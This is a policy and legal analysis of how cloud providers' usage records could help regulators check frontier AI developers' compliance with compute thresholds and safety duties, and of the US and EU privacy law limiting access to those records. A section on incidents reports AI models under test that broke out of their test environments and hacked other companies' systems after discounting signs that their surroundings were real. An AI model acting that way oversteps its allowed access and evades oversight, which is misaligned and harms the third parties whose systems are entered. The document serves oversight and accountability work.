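California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) calls it the first American law to use a compute threshold this way. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Under the law, as summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 53* digest, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

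As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has definitions similar to those in California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, points out that both laws impose obligations only on developers, unlike California's vetoed SB 1047. Neither law gives a regulator a new way to obtain the provider's records, but California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has a general power to subpoena business records in an investigation.

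As with any compute threshold, providers' records can show more reliably that a company falls outside these laws than that it falls under them. Spending on chips also doesn't show revenue, so a regulator would have to check the $500 million test with tax returns or accounts.

Anyone can see whether a developer has published its framework, but it is harder to tell whether the developer follows it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run new safety tests whenever training compute grows fourfold. The provider's records could help establish when compute reached that threshold, and an auditor could then look for tests from around that date. The records would be little help in checking a promise like "we will test each model before using it internally", because a provider cannot see which model is running.

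*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), says that under SB 53 California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Cloud records could be only a small part of that system, since most of the companies' claims are about the models themselves.

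### Testing, safeguards and security

A provider's ordinary records do not show whether a developer ran a particular safety test or what the results were. Testing a model means giving it prompts and recording its answers, which looks to the provider like any other inference. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider would need access to the customer's code and data to verify that an evaluation had taken place.

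The records can occasionally contradict a very specific claim. For example, a developer might state that it tested a model on a certain cluster for two weeks in May, when the allocation log shows that it returned the cluster in April. A developer can avoid being contradicted in this way by giving no location or dates.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of verifying safety work. It lists compliance with evaluation and mitigation protocols among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon, along with the amount of compute and how much goes to training or inference. However, its methods go beyond billing data to include audits by people with some access to the developer, and software that creates audit trails that are hard to falsify.

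The records also can't be used to check safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. A model with good safeguards uses almost the same hardware as one with none.

The duty to protect model weights is slightly different because the cloud company is partly responsible for it. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model. In a rented data centre, the best evidence of physical protection includes the provider's visitor logs, security audits and repair records. These records can show that the building was well guarded, but a thief is more likely to steal the weights by using an employee's password than by breaking in.

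Network meters might reveal the theft of a model's weights. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. If a training cluster that usually sends out very little data suddenly sent 2 terabytes to an unknown address, the provider would have reason to warn its customer. But many developers train a model with one company and serve it with another, so they make transfers of that size legitimately. A thief could also avoid a sudden spike in traffic by copying the weights slowly.

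### What the federal bills would add

None of the three main congressional bills on frontier AI from late 2026 has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison describes roles for developers, independent verification organisations and government evaluators, but mentions none for compute providers.

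#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the bill in July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among the sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and its details may differ from those below.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. It also adds a spending test. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

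Invoices are much better evidence of spending than of training compute. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 billion would pay for about 15,000 H100s used continuously for three years. But the definition covers spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, and does not list serving a finished model to customers. Suppose a developer pays its cloud providers $1.6 billion over three years and attributes 45% of it to serving customers. That leaves $880 million for development, which is below the $1 billion limit before the developer adds salaries and other costs. The providers can confirm the $1.6 billion, and their telemetry might show whether the 45% is plausible.

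The bill would also require large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer would have to name everyone with a beneficial interest of at least 5%. If a provider's payment records showed that a company the developer had not named was regularly paying its bills, that would not prove ownership, but an investigator could ask what the company was getting in return.

The July text gives auditors and licensed verification organisations access to a developer's records and systems, which they could use to get invoices and cloud logs through the developer's own account. The bill bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Amazon and Google, as investors in Anthropic, therefore could not audit it, but they could still supply records to its auditor.

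A developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If an allocation log showed that a violation had started 30 days earlier than the developer claimed, the maximum fine would rise by $30 million.

#### MONITOR, SAFE and other proposals

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Cloud records would add little to checks on this duty, because a public release is easy to see and the developer may run the new model on machines that already serve an old one.

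The SAFE AI Act offers a better use for the records. Three House members, including one Republican, published its outline in November. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a later draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

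Computing power is the obvious input to limit. A provider could accurately report how many chip-hours a developer used in a month, but if the limit covered only development, the provider would have to separate those hours from the hours spent serving the developer's customers. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Under a bill that California State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, large developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they split their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). Cloud providers' records could confirm a developer's total compute and help check the share used to serve customers. They could not separate safety research from other research, because an experiment to make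 a model more honest uses the same chips in the same way as an experiment to make it better at coding.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Cloud providers could help enforce the pause by looking for large clusters that appeared to be training models. They could do far less to enforce the ban on superintelligent systems, because it depends on what a system can do. They would face the same problem with Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

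An older Senate bill says more about cloud companies than these descriptions do. LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, says the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 calls for a plan that includes proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud inputs. Congress would only consider this plan, so any duty on providers would probably require a further law.

### The duties and the records side by side

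In the table, "confirm" means that the record is good evidence by itself. "Suggest" means that it makes a claim more or less likely.

| Developer's duty or legal test | Contracts, payments and correspondence | Chip-hours and allocation log | Telemetry and network records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ (EU) or 10²⁶ (California, New York, FRONTIER) | No evidence of the amount used | Confirm that a total was too low; otherwise only an upper limit | Suggest that training took place and how much it used |
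| Notifying the Commission on time | Confirm when the developer reserved hardware | Confirm when it received the machines | Suggest when training began |
| Documenting training time and energy (EU) | No evidence | Confirm the longest possible training time | Suggest both figures |
| Spending on AI development (FRONTIER) | Confirm payments for compute | Suggest the share for development | Suggest the share for development |
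| Disclosing owners (FRONTIER) | Suggest an undisclosed backer | No evidence | No evidence |
| Following a safety framework | No evidence | Suggest when a compute-based promise applied | Suggest when a compute-based promise applied |
| Testing models | No evidence | Contradict a claim about a particular cluster and date | No evidence |
| Safeguards against misuse | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
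| Securing model weights | Confirm some of the provider's own security measures | No evidence | Suggest a theft |
| Summarising training data (EU) | No evidence | No evidence | Volume only |
| Reporting incidents | Confirm when the provider passed on a complaint | Confirm which customer had a machine | Suggest which outside systems it contacted |
| Limits on compute (SAFE draft) | Confirm the total bought | Confirm the total available | Suggest how the developer used it |

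### A declaration just under the threshold

The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. One of these auditors might examine a developer that says it trained its newest model with 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations, 10% below the American threshold. That figure is far above the European threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission whatever the auditor finds.

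The developer rented H100s from two providers. The first supplied 32,000 chips for 120 days, or 92.2 million chip-hours, and the second supplied 16,000 for 90 days, or 34.6 million. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the combined 126.7 million chip-hours could have produced about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Even well below that speed, the invoiced chip-hours could have been enough to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the auditor asks the developer to account for every chip-hour.

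| Use, according to the developer | Chip-hours (millions) | Counted in the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the new model | 60.0 | Yes, about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 20.0 | Yes, about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Serving earlier models to customers | 15.0 | No |
| Small experiments | 12.0 | No |
| An abandoned training run | 9.0 | No |
| Idle time and repairs | 6.7 | No |
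| No explanation | 4.0 | No |
| Total on the two invoices | 126.7 | |

The developer's training logs record 34% utilisation for pretraining and 25% for the later stages, which gives the declared total. The auditor can then test individual rows against the providers' other records. The second provider's network meters should show steady traffic to the internet from the machines that served customers, and the first provider's power readings should show a long, steady run that used about 60 million chip-hours. If both do, the auditor has reason to believe most of the table.

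The abandoned run is harder to check. The developer says that it stopped the run because of a fault and started again from scratch. At 34% utilisation, those 9 million chip-hours amount to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer actually continued from a saved copy of the abandoned model, those operations count towards the new model's total, bringing it to about 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. The provider's records look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the developer's saved copies and training logs to tell which happened.

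The unexplained 4 million chip-hours matter less. Even if the developer used all of them on the new model at 34% utilisation, the total would be only 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations. They could have gone to forgotten test machines or to a project the developer doesn't want to discuss. The experiments matter more because they could add up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Any that produced weights or training data for the final model might count as part of its training, though those that only helped the developer choose a design ordinarily would not.

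Reinforcement learning could instead lower the total, because part of it is inference. If the auditor decided that the threshold covered only the operations that adjusted the model, the total could fall well below 9.0 × 10²⁵. California's definition includes computing for reinforcement learning but does not give a method for dividing it up, so the developer and the auditor could agree on every invoice and still disagree about the total.

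The invoices make it harder for a developer to lie. To hide 30 million chip-hours of training, it would have to list them elsewhere in the table, where the provider's telemetry might show that the entry is false. The developer could avoid this by using a third provider that the auditor didn't know about. The auditor should also search the developer's accounts for payments to other cloud companies, and ask whether an investor or affiliate paid for any computing power.

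### Records as evidence after an incident

In 2026, AI models being tested entered real systems outside their test environments. When Representative Sara Jacobs released the SAFE outline, she cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

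That conclusion depends on records of what the models read, wrote and did, which the developer or its testing contractor keeps. A compute provider does not usually have this information. It is unclear whether any of the investigators also used a cloud company's logs.

A cloud company could help establish where an attack came from. Suppose a firm finds that someone read its database at 2:14 a.m. on 3 May from an internet address belonging to a cloud company. The cloud company's records can show which customer was using the address at that minute. This evidence does not depend on the developer's honesty. The victim has to give an exact time, because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers.

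The customer may turn out to be a testing contractor, which then has to say which model it was testing. The company that rents out the AI chips may know nothing about the attack. When a model uses software tools, a separate, ordinary computer usually carries out its instructions, and that computer may belong to a different provider. The AI chips only produce text, so the traffic leaving them would look like any other user's.

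The provider's correspondence with a developer could help check whether the developer met reporting deadlines. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Cloud companies often forward complaints about attacks to the customer responsible. The date on a forwarded complaint would be good evidence of when the developer first heard about the problem.

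Some break-ins by models may fall outside the state laws' reporting duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these laws' definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. A model that entered a database without causing such harm might not qualify. The FRONTIER text covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

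Connection logs might be most useful for checking that a developer's report is complete. If the developer reports one victim, but the logs show that the test machine sent large amounts of data to three other companies, an investigator can ask those companies to check their systems. Most such connections will be harmless, since software routinely connects to outside services for updates and documentation. The investigator would also have to move quickly, and some logs may be unavailable. On AWS, for example, a customer can get detailed logs of network connections only if it switched them on before the incident.

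## What do privacy and constitutional law allow?

An investigator who knows which provider has the relevant logs still needs legal authority to obtain them. In the United States, the main obstacle is a 1986 statute, the Stored Communications Act, rather than the Constitution. A federal or state agency can usually get a cloud customer's name and payment details with a subpoena. For most usage records, it needs a court order or a warrant, which courts issue only in criminal investigations. European data protection law, by contrast, protects the names and logins of a customer's staff but mostly doesn't cover the company's chip-hours.

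### Is rented computing a "remote computing service"?

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects the home most strongly. Kerr (2004), in *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act*, explains that internet users have no home online, only a block of storage on someone else's computer. The Stored Communications Act protects that storage. It also covers companies that process data for others, a service businesses already used for work such as payroll when the Act passed in 1986.

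The Act calls such a company a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Renting servers from AWS or Azure fits this definition well, because anyone can open an account and customers use the machines over a network. The wording is old, however, and Pell's paper for a series marking the law's 40th anniversary proposes a definition of "processing services" that reflects modern systems.

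The Act covers only services offered "to the public", and some of the largest deals may not qualify. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois took the phrase to mean the community at large, so the Act did not cover a company that had given a contractor access to its internal email. Amazon sells computing to the public even if it negotiates a special contract with Anthropic. It is less clear whether SpaceX does when it leases a whole data centre to one developer. The Act probably does not cover Google's supply of chips to its own AI teams or a landlord's lease of a building.

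Where the Act doesn't apply, the supplier can choose to give its records to the government unless its contract forbids this, and an agency can demand them with an ordinary subpoena. A private lease worth billions may therefore have less protection under the Act than a student's $20 cloud account.

### Giving records to the government and to others

Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, a provider that serves the public must not knowingly give a government agency "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" or customer. A customer can sue a provider that breaks this rule. The provider may disclose records if the customer consents. The U.S. Code (2010) also allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, or to respond to an emergency that the provider believes in good faith could cause death or serious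 injury. A provider whose customer has paid with a stolen card can go to the police, and a provider that believes an AI model running on its machines is attacking a hospital can hand over the logs at once. A mere suspicion that a customer has trained an undeclared model doesn't fit any of these exceptions.

The same law lets the provider give those records to "any person other than a governmental entity". Congress was mainly concerned about the government, so the Act does not stop AWS from telling an auditor or a rival provider how many chips a customer rented. Providers rely on this freedom when they exchange fraud data, and would rely on it to compare customer lists, as Heim and Egan suggested. Contracts, privacy promises and antitrust law may still forbid some disclosures. The term "governmental entity" covers only federal, state and local bodies in the United States, so the Act does not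 appear to stop an American provider from volunteering usage records to the European Commission.

A government could try to use this gap by getting the records through a private company. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips similarly collects lists of remote users through exporters. An exporter is not those users' cloud provider, so the prohibition doesn't directly cover it. If the government set up a private body just to collect records that an agency could not, a court might treat that body as part of the government.

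The Act probably does not cover combined figures that identify nobody, because they do not pertain to a particular customer. But a figure for "all AI training in Tennessee" might describe only one or two companies, and a reader could easily work out which ones.

#### The conflict with the 2024 proposal

Four groups warned of a conflict between the prohibition and a rule that the Commerce Department (2024) proposed, under which providers would have reported foreign customers' large training runs. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, said that the reporting requirement would "compel violations" of the Act. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, called it inconsistent with the Act and asked the department to fix or explain the inconsistency. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* found a direct conflict, and BSA, another software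 trade association, asked the department to revise the reporting duties to avoid one.

The proposal rested partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president require records and reports about transactions it covers. The government could have argued that this general power overrides the specific ban on disclosing customer records in the Stored Communications Act. The critics seem to have the better argument, because that act lists the ways an agency can obtain such records and a reporting rule is not among them. The department never adopted the rule, so no court decided the question.

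The objection did not apply to the duty to keep records, because a provider that verifies a customer's identity and stores the result has disclosed nothing to the government. The annual certifications would have described how the provider checked its customers, without naming them. Congress could expressly authorise the reports in a new Act. State legislatures have less freedom, because federal law overrides state law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the state's Attorney General access to operators' customer checks, which would probably have led to the same conflict.

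### What a subpoena reaches

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a provider to hand over basic customer information in response to an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue itself. This information consists of the customer's name, address, telephone connection records or session times and durations, length and types of service, subscriber numbers or identities (including temporary network addresses), and means and source of payment. For other records, the agency generally needs a warrant, a court order or the customer's consent.

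The list predates AI clouds, so matching it to a provider's records takes some interpretation:

| Provider's record | Would a subpoena be enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number | Yes | On the list |
| Card or bank account, and who pays | Yes | "Means and source of payment" |
| Date the account opened, kinds of service used | Yes | "Length of service" and "types of service" |
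| Login times and IP addresses | Yes | Session times and temporary network addresses |
| Amounts on invoices | Probably not | An amount is neither a means nor a source of payment |
| Chip-hours and allocation log | Probably not | Depends on the meaning of "session" |
| Commands that create or delete machines | No | Not on the list |
| Power, network and chip telemetry | No | Not on the list |
| Beneficial owners, stated purpose of the rental | Probably not | Not on the list, unless "identity" includes them |
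| Code, training data, model weights | No | Contents, which have stronger protection |

How much an agency could learn about a customer's computing depends on the meaning of "session times and durations". If a session is a person's login, the records would reveal little. If it includes the time a rented machine runs, an agency could reconstruct most of the chip-hours. For the start-up that rented 1,250 eight-chip servers for 90 days, it could calculate all 21.6 million chip-hours from the type of server and the start and end times. The phrase appears beside telephone connection records on the list, which favours the narrower reading.

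An agency seeking a court order for the remaining records must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Prosecutors investigating export violations or theft can often meet this standard. A regulator checking whether a developer passed a compute threshold normally can't, because missing a notification or publishing an incomplete safety report is usually a civil matter. A search warrant has the same limitation, because it requires probable cause that the search will find evidence of a crime.

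Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep usage records and release them only under existing legal powers. In the United States, those powers give a civil regulator little access to the most useful records. California's Attorney General could subpoena Amazon for the name on an account, but probably not for the account's chip-hours. The Attorney General could instead subpoena the developer for its invoices, since the Act restricts providers and not their customers, but the developer's copies are less independent evidence.

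Consent is the simplest way around the problem. If a law required frontier developers to authorise their providers to report usage, the providers could do so without breaking the Act. This would not work for a customer trying to avoid detection, because it would not give that authorisation.

Under the Act, customer content includes both what a customer sends to the service and what the service creates by processing it. Model weights are in the second group, because the rented chips calculate them from training data that the customer uploaded. If the developer serves its model from the same machines, those machines also hold its users' conversations. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) argues that the government needs a warrant for those conversations too. The text of the Act would let an agency obtain some stored contents with a subpoena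 and notice to the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the large providers insist on one for customers' content.

### A customer's privacy in records that others hold

The government carries out a search under the Fourth Amendment when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the telephone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A cloud invoice resembles both, because the provider needs the information to run its business and the customer knows that the provider has it. *Cloud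 Cover* uses the analogy of a rental locker, where a person can expect privacy in its contents but not necessarily in the rental record.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than bank records, and that people do not really choose to share them, because carrying a phone is part of ordinary life.

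The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding on 29 June that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data from Google, even though the data covered only two hours and he had turned on the feature that recorded it. Police investigating a credit union robbery had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data for 19 users, then more detailed data for nine, and finally the names of three, including Chatrie. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) calls the ruling a significant extension of *Carpenter*.

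The ruling most strongly supports developers' privacy claims over their files. The majority compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer's code and weights are documents of this kind.

Records of a developer's chip-hours are much less like the data in *Chatrie*, because they do not reveal where anybody went and the provider creates them for its own billing. The Court's second reason might help a developer a little, since training a frontier model without using somebody's data centre is nearly impossible. But a company choosing a supplier for a billion-dollar contract chooses more deliberately than a person switching on a phone. *Miller* and *Smith* are still law, and a court would probably apply them to ordinary usage records.

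Some access records are legally riskier for an agency to collect, such as the device locations that AWS and CoreWeave may hold. Those locations, if collected for a developer's engineers, would be similar to information the Supreme Court has now protected twice. IP addresses alone are safer to collect, because several appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

Courts could still move the boundary. Fallon contrasts *Chatrie* with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would abandon the third-party doctrine and ask whether the government had searched a person's own "papers" or "effects". That approach would protect a developer's files, but perhaps not its usage records. Under its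 contract with Meta, for example, CoreWeave owns the statistics it compiles from its logs.

### A provider's right to object

A provider also has rights in its own business records, regardless of its customers' rights. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep records of customers' transactions. The Court reasoned that keeping a record was not a search because the government still needed legal process to see it. This is strong legal support for requiring cloud companies to keep usage records.

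The Court also upheld a duty on banks to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. That is the closest precedent for reporting computing use above a threshold. But the Court did not decide the depositors' own Fourth Amendment challenge to those reports, because none had shown that they made such a transaction. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions.

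In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The same ordinance required hotels to record each guest's name, payment method, room and dates of stay, and to keep the register for 90 days. The hotels did not challenge those recordkeeping duties. A hotel register is very similar to a cloud company's allocation log, which lists machines instead of rooms. The Court objected to the inspection rule because a hotel that refused risked immediate arrest, with no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand was proper. An administrative subpoena that the hotel could challenge before complying would have been enough.

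The Supreme Court allows looser rules for inspecting closely regulated industries, but it has named only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running vehicle scrapyards. Cloud computing has no comparable history of regulation, so a cloud company could expect at least as much protection as hotels have.

New York City tried regular reporting instead of inspection. A 2018 ordinance required home-rental platforms to send the city monthly data on all local listings, including hosts' names, addresses and payments. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge temporarily blocked the ordinance after finding that the platforms would probably win their Fourth Amendment challenge. The city was demanding a huge volume of records without suspecting any particular host, and the platforms had no opportunity for review beforehand. The case settled, and the city adopted a narrower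 law with quarterly reports.

*Airbnb* is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and governments routinely require other businesses to file reports. But the ruling shows how a court might treat a demand for every cloud customer's records. A demand for a report on 50 very large companies would be easier to defend than one covering millions of accounts, especially if the provider could challenge the demand before paying a penalty.

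### Lu's argument about monitoring

In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) applies these doctrines to rules that would require providers to monitor AI training. Lu argues, mainly from premises about searches, that the government can probably require providers to report objective usage figures, but that compelling them to inspect encrypted content would probably be unconstitutional.

**A provider can become an agent of the government.** The Fourth Amendment restricts a private company's searches of its customers' files if the company searches mainly to help the government, but not if it searches for its own reasons. Most of the cases involve online services that looked for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires these services to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In one case, a court accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons for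 looking. In another, the court found that Google was not an agent because no law had compelled its scanning. On this reasoning, Lu thinks the 2024 Commerce proposal would not have made providers government agents, since it required them to report only the training runs they knew about. A law ordering them to examine customers' training data would be different, because they have no public history of doing that for their own reasons.

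Appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company acted as the government's agent. Several of these tests depend on the company's motives, and large companies usually have more than one motive. Providers already have good business reasons to measure power, network traffic and chip use, so a duty to report those measurements would be less likely to make them agents than a duty to read files. But a court may not need to consider agency when a law directly orders a company to hand over its records, because the government is then making the demand itself, as in *Patel* and *Airbnb*.

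If a private company has already examined a file, the government can usually repeat the examination without a warrant, but it needs a warrant to look further. Appeals courts disagree about whether an officer may open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed. The courts that allowed it relied on the software's accuracy in matching known images. Most of a workload classifier's alerts may be false, so they are much weaker evidence and would hardly justify opening a customer's files without a warrant.

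**Customers reasonably expect their encrypted content to be private.** Courts have long protected closed containers, and Lu compares encryption to a lock. Customers of the major clouds can hide data from the provider by keeping their own encryption keys and using confidential computing. *Chatrie*, decided after Lu's note, strengthens the premise that customers' expectation of privacy is reasonable.

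The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2001 that encryption, like writing in a foreign language, does not create a right to privacy if the government manages to decipher it. Lu answers that a key excludes other people, whereas anyone can learn a language. The lock analogy is less convincing when the provider holds the key, as it often does with default encryption. Some courts have found that users consented to searches by accepting a provider's terms of service, while others, including the one in *Warshak*, have found that a provider's limited right of access did not end the user's privacy. According to Lu, none of the three largest cloud providers tells customers that it will monitor their content for law enforcement.

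**Usage figures are ordinary business records.** Lu expects purchases, usage logs and details of the machines supplied to fall under the third-party doctrine, as the dialled numbers did in *Smith*. This is persuasive for chip-hours but less certain for detailed telemetry. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city utility conducted a search when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did at home. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data for prosecution. A data centre is not a home, but power readings taken several times a second might similarly reveal work that the customer had encrypted.

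Lu's conclusion about usage figures also concerns only the Constitution. Even if the Fourth Amendment does not protect a customer's chip-hours, the Stored Communications Act still does.

The note also considers the First Amendment, under which the government can usually require companies to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial commercial information if the burden is not excessive. A statement that a customer used 20 million chip-hours would qualify, but a judgement that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, since the provider would have to give an uncertain opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court took a similar view of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

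Lu goes further and argues that making a provider write software to defeat its own encryption would be compelled speech. The argument relies on cases that treat some computer code as expression. Critics reply that code that only makes a machine work is not expressive, and that many ordinary regulations require companies to change their software. The courts have not settled the question. Apple raised the same argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

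### Personal data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, not about companies as such. If the French developer Mistral rents 10,000 accelerators, its chip-hours, company name and registered address are not personal data. The name, work email and login history of the engineer who manages the account are personal data, as is the identity of a beneficial owner who is a person. Company data can become personal when it reveals something about an individual, as it might for a consultant who is a firm's only employee.

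Replacing names with pseudonyms does not necessarily exempt a log from privacy law. Microsoft can still link many of its pseudonymous service records to users, so for Microsoft they are personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymous records that are personal data for one holder might not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A regulator could therefore reduce its own obligations by receiving records without the key that links pseudonyms to users.

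Anyone who collects or shares personal data needs one of the GDPR's legal bases. A provider can record an administrator's details because it needs them to perform its contract. It can report them to an authority if EU or member state law requires this, but an American reporting rule does not count. The provider could claim a "legitimate interest" in complying with foreign law, but the Court of Justice made this harder in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It said that a private company cannot in principle rely on an interest in helping law enforcement that is unrelated to its business.

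Two other principles limit what personal data a European scheme could collect and how long it could keep it. Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires. To check whether a company has crossed a training threshold, a regulator needs the company's name, its chip-hours and perhaps one business contact, but not every engineer's IP address. Storage limitation means keeping personal data no longer than necessary. The provider could keep chip-hours for five years and delete the engineers' names much sooner.

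#### The rulings on blanket retention

The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that make telecoms companies keep everybody's communications data in case the police need it. It struck down an EU directive of this kind in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and ruled against similar national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016). Records of whom people contacted, when and from where can reveal a lot about their private lives, and these laws covered people with no connection to any crime.

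Under the exceptions set out in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a government facing a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security can order general retention for a limited period, subject to review. Governments can also require targeted retention to fight serious crime. In 2024 the Court also allowed general retention of IP addresses for ordinary offences, if companies store them separately enough from other data that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's life.

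These rulings mainly interpret a directive on electronic communications, and renting out processors is not a telecoms service. But the 2020 judgment also covered hosting companies, which store material for their customers. The Court held that the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prevent a general and indiscriminate duty on them to retain personal data. Cloud providers often act as hosts, so a rule like India's, requiring five years of identity and IP records for every customer, would be vulnerable to legal challenge in the EU. A duty to keep records of the chip-hours used by a few dozen companies would be much safer, because it would be targeted and would involve hardly any personal data.

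#### Foreign demands and criminal evidence

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data to foreign authorities. Under Article 48, EU law recognises a foreign court's or agency's order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The provider can still use the GDPR's other grounds for transfers, but these are narrow. For example, the exception for a company's compelling interests applies only to non-repetitive transfers, so it would not cover a quarterly report.

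The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a similar rule for data that is not personal. Cloud providers must take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing such data held in the EU if access would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires reasons and proportionality and the order is specific, for example by identifying a suspect or an infringement. A foreign court must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. If the provider complies, it must hand over as little data as possible. These rules clearly matter for customers' files, and they may also cover a provider's own usage records because the wording refers broadly to non-personal data.

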